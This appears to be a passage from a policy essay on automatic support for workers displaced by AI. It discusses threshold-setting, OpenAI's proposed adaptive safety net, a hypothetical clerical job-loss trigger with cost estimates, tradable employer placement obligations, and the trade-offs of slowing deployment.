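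The study's support for the Berkeley proposal is also not fully independent, because its co-authors include Raman, Newman and Jackson from the Berkeley centre. Many of the co-authors also served on the panel. A planned follow-up may be more informative about company frameworks. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the team will examine public documents from AI developers and large companies to see whether their responses are proportionate to the experts' concern.

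### Who should choose the number

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts between August and October 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds. They also ran a public consultation during this period. They started from the view that it was unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. In the survey results that the Berkeley researchers cite, most AI experts preferred that third parties set the thresholds. These findings concern AI systems in general, so they offer only indirect guidance on employment.

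The case for having someone other than the developer set the limit is stronger for job loss than for weapons, because a developer earns money when a customer uses its AI to replace bookkeepers. An elected government at least has a mandate to weigh the bookkeepers' losses against lower prices and higher profits.

Governments, though, may also want a loose limit, for example because they want faster growth or fear falling behind another country. Saeri and colleagues worry that developers under competitive pressure will push governments towards weaker rules, so that the two groups with the most responsibility both fail.

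One protection is to have one body set the limit and another report whether the country has exceeded it. A legislature could write the limit into law, and an independent statistics agency could publish the job-loss figures. If losses passed the limit, the response would start without another vote, which would make it harder for ministers to explain away an inconvenient result.

### OpenAI's automatic safety net

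On 6 April 2026 OpenAI released a 13-page paper of policy ideas, which its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes as "early and exploratory". According to the company's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, governments should first make sure that unemployment insurance, food assistance and Social Security can handle large numbers of people. They should then define cash payments, training and wage insurance that "expand when AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job.

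Anthropic had already grouped its policy ideas by degree of disruption, but OpenAI goes further by suggesting that public support should expand automatically when certain thresholds are passed. Its summary does not specify the thresholds' values, the indicator or who would set them. Nor does it say that OpenAI must delay or restrict a model if a threshold is passed. OpenAI also discusses this support separately from its proposals on frontier risk, such as audits and plans for containing dangerous models.

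Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026) reports that many readers questioned how far to trust OpenAI's motives. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) describes many of OpenAI's ideas as politically implausible unless AI causes enough disruption to realign American political coalitions. An automatic trigger might be easier to pass than immediate spending because legislators could approve it while the cost was still hypothetical, though they would still have to agree on who pays.

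The United States already has a programme, Extended Benefits, that automatically adds weeks of unemployment benefit in a state where unemployment is high and rising. Nobody has to establish why unemployment rose. Under one optional rule, the state's unemployment rate must average at least 6.5% over three months and be at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the two previous years. The federal and state governments normally split the cost.

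OpenAI's phrase "AI-driven disruption" makes the task much harder, because it seems to require proof that AI caused the disruption. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticises OpenAI's proposal for offering temporary help to workers affected by "industry-specific displacement", and compares this with the restrictive rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct American programme for people who lost jobs because of foreign trade. Workers qualified only after officials certified that trade had contributed to their job losses.

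A test of whether AI caused a job loss would exclude many people who deserve help, since even economists with millions of payroll records cannot say how many jobs AI has eliminated. Governments could avoid this problem by choosing which occupations to watch based on their exposure to AI and supporting anyone in them who loses a job. Some of those people would have lost their jobs even without AI, but they would still need the money.

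### One trigger over a hypothetical year

Suppose a country with 160 million workers employs 20 million of them as clerks at the start of 2028. Under its law, support starts when clerical employment has been more than 4% below its January level for two quarters in a row and employment in the rest of the economy has not fallen. The second condition is meant to leave ordinary recessions to other programmes. The statistics agency publishes each quarter's figures about seven weeks after the quarter ends.

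| Quarter ending | Fall in clerical employment since January | Jobs | Figures published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 2% | 400,000 | 20 May | Below the threshold |
| June 2028 | 4.5% | 900,000 | 20 August | First quarter above it |
| September 2028 | 5.5% | 1.1 million | 20 November | Second quarter above it, so support starts |

If the benefits office needs six weeks to prepare, it makes the first payments in early January 2029. A clerk who lost her job on 15 January 2028 and was entitled to 26 weeks of ordinary benefit received her last payment in mid-July, so she has had no support for almost six months. The law could entitle her to back payments, but by then she may have sold her car or taken the first job she could find.

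Waiting for only one quarter above the threshold would start the payments three months earlier but cause more false alarms. Weekly unemployment claims would provide an even faster signal, but they would reflect dismissals but not the vacancies that employers leave unfilled.

Suppose that, of the 1.1 million missing jobs, employers dismissed 440,000 clerks and left 660,000 posts empty when people retired or moved on. That split would be consistent with the payroll research, which found that employment fell mainly because of reduced hiring. Support for dismissed workers would do nothing about the 60% of jobs lost through unfilled posts. A school leaver who would have filled one of those posts has no previous salary to insure and has probably not worked long enough to claim unemployment benefit. Helping school leavers would require another measure, such as a subsidy for employers who hire beginners.

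The trigger would also miss job losses in small occupations. If half of the country's 50,000 medical transcribers lost their jobs and no other clerks did, clerical employment would fall by barely 0.1%. If a recession began in July, employment elsewhere would fall too, and the proviso meant to isolate AI's effect would block support for dismissed clerks just when they found it hardest to get other work.

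Extended Benefits would not fill the gap. If all 440,000 dismissed clerks were unemployed at once, the national unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.3 percentage points. A state with 4.5% unemployment would remain far below the 6.5% threshold unless the dismissals were heavily concentrated there.

### Insurance and obligations on employers

The cost of transition insurance depends mostly on how many people find new work and how much less it pays. Suppose 300,000 of the dismissed clerks move from jobs paying $60,000 to jobs paying $45,000, and the insurance covers half the difference for two years:

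300,000 × ($60,000 − $45,000) × 0.5 = $2.25 billion a year.

This comes to about $14 per year for each of 160 million workers. If AI developers sold $150 billion of services in the country, a 1.5% levy on those sales would also cover it. Searchlight Institute argues that AI companies should pay into the system. Developers would probably pass on some of the levy through higher prices, but the businesses that use AI would then be the ones paying that part.

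Wage insurance rewards people for returning to work by covering part of the lost pay when, for example, a clerk takes a lower-paid job. But it doesn't help the 140,000 people who have not found a job, so it would have to be offered alongside unemployment benefits.

Another approach puts the duty on the employer who makes the cuts. The national tolerance in the previous section required at least 60% of displaced workers to find comparable work within a year. A regulator could apply that percentage to each employer and let employers trade, much as companies trade carbon emission permits.

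For example, a bank that automates 1,000 posts would have to place 600 people in comparable jobs. Finding and training for each job costs the bank $20,000. A hospital group that is short of administrators can train and hire a displaced clerk for $8,000, and it sells its surplus placements for $12,000 each. The bank places 300 people itself and buys 300 placements:

300 × $12,000 = $3.6 million,

compared with $6 million if it had placed these people too. The hospital group makes $1.2 million, and all 600 people have work.

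Trading makes the duty cheaper, but it also means that firms gain or lose money depending on how displacement is defined. The bank could leave posts unfilled when people left and claim that it had displaced nobody. A new online bank that never employed clerks would owe nothing, even if it took the older bank's customers. The hospital group might also sell credit for people it would have hired anyway. Like the insurance, the obligation would protect dismissed workers better than people who are never hired.

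| Scheme | Trigger | Action | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's adaptive safety net | AI-driven disruption above thresholds not yet defined | More cash support, training and wage insurance | Taxpayers; OpenAI also suggests taxing capital and AI-driven gains more | Governments |
| US Extended Benefits | High and rising unemployment in a state | More weeks of unemployment benefit | Federal and state governments | Legislatures set the rule; official figures determine when it applies |
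| Transition insurance in the example | Two quarters of clerical job losses above 4% | Half of the lost pay for two years | All workers, or AI developers through a levy | The legislature |
| Tradable obligation in the example | An employer automates posts | Comparable work for 60% of the people displaced | The employer | A regulator sets the percentage; employers choose how to meet it |

### Slow deployment, compensate workers or wait

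Slowing deployment can prevent dismissals that later payments would not fully make up for. If 4% of the 20 million clerks retire or change occupation every year, employers could in principle cut 800,000 posts a year without dismissing anyone. If they cut 2 million in one year, at least 1.2 million people who wanted to stay would lose their jobs. Compensation may also fail when people need it most. One expert on Saeri and colleagues' panel feared that a slow spread of job losses would reduce tax receipts and leave governments with huge deficits, unable to act.

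But the jobs still disappear, as they did under the insurer's slower plan. Slowing down also works badly if only one company or country does it. A developer that delays its model may lose customers to a rival, and a country that delays adoption may lose work to firms abroad, along with the taxes that would have funded support. The case for slowing down is therefore strongest where a regulator can cover a whole industry whose work cannot easily move.

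Supporters of compensation can point out that the gains are large enough to share. The employers of the 1.1 million missing clerks save

1.1 million × $60,000 = $66 billion a year

in wages, before paying for the software. Even $30,000 a year for every lost or unfilled job would cost only half of that.

Nobody has to share the gains unless a law requires it. OpenAI itself argues, in a passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, that earlier technological transitions "required proactive political choices" to spread their benefits. If a government allows rapid deployment now and promises compensation later, workers bear the risk that the compensation never comes. A law that funds support before jobs disappear would remove much of that risk.

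There is also a reasonable case for waiting. Employment across all occupations in the ADP payroll data rose between 2022 and 2026, and the shortfall among young workers may have causes other than AI. If displaced clerks soon found equally productive work, delaying automation by a year could cost the economy up to $66 billion, minus the price of the software, and protect few people. Workers could also use early subsidies to train for occupations that AI later takes over.

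This argument is much stronger against a delay than against insurance that pays only when people lose income. If the trigger went off by mistake, the wage insurance would cost at most $2.25 billion a year, about a thirtieth as much as the delay. Waiting to design the insurance would also delay support. In the hypothetical year, support arrived twelve months after the first dismissals even though the law was already in place. Many of the clerks would have waited far longer if legislators had started writing the law only after seeing the November figures.

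The standard of proof should depend on the response to job loss. A legislature could set a low threshold for investigating an occupation, a higher one for compensating its workers, and the highest for restricting AI deployment. Only the restrictions would need strong evidence that AI had caused the losses.
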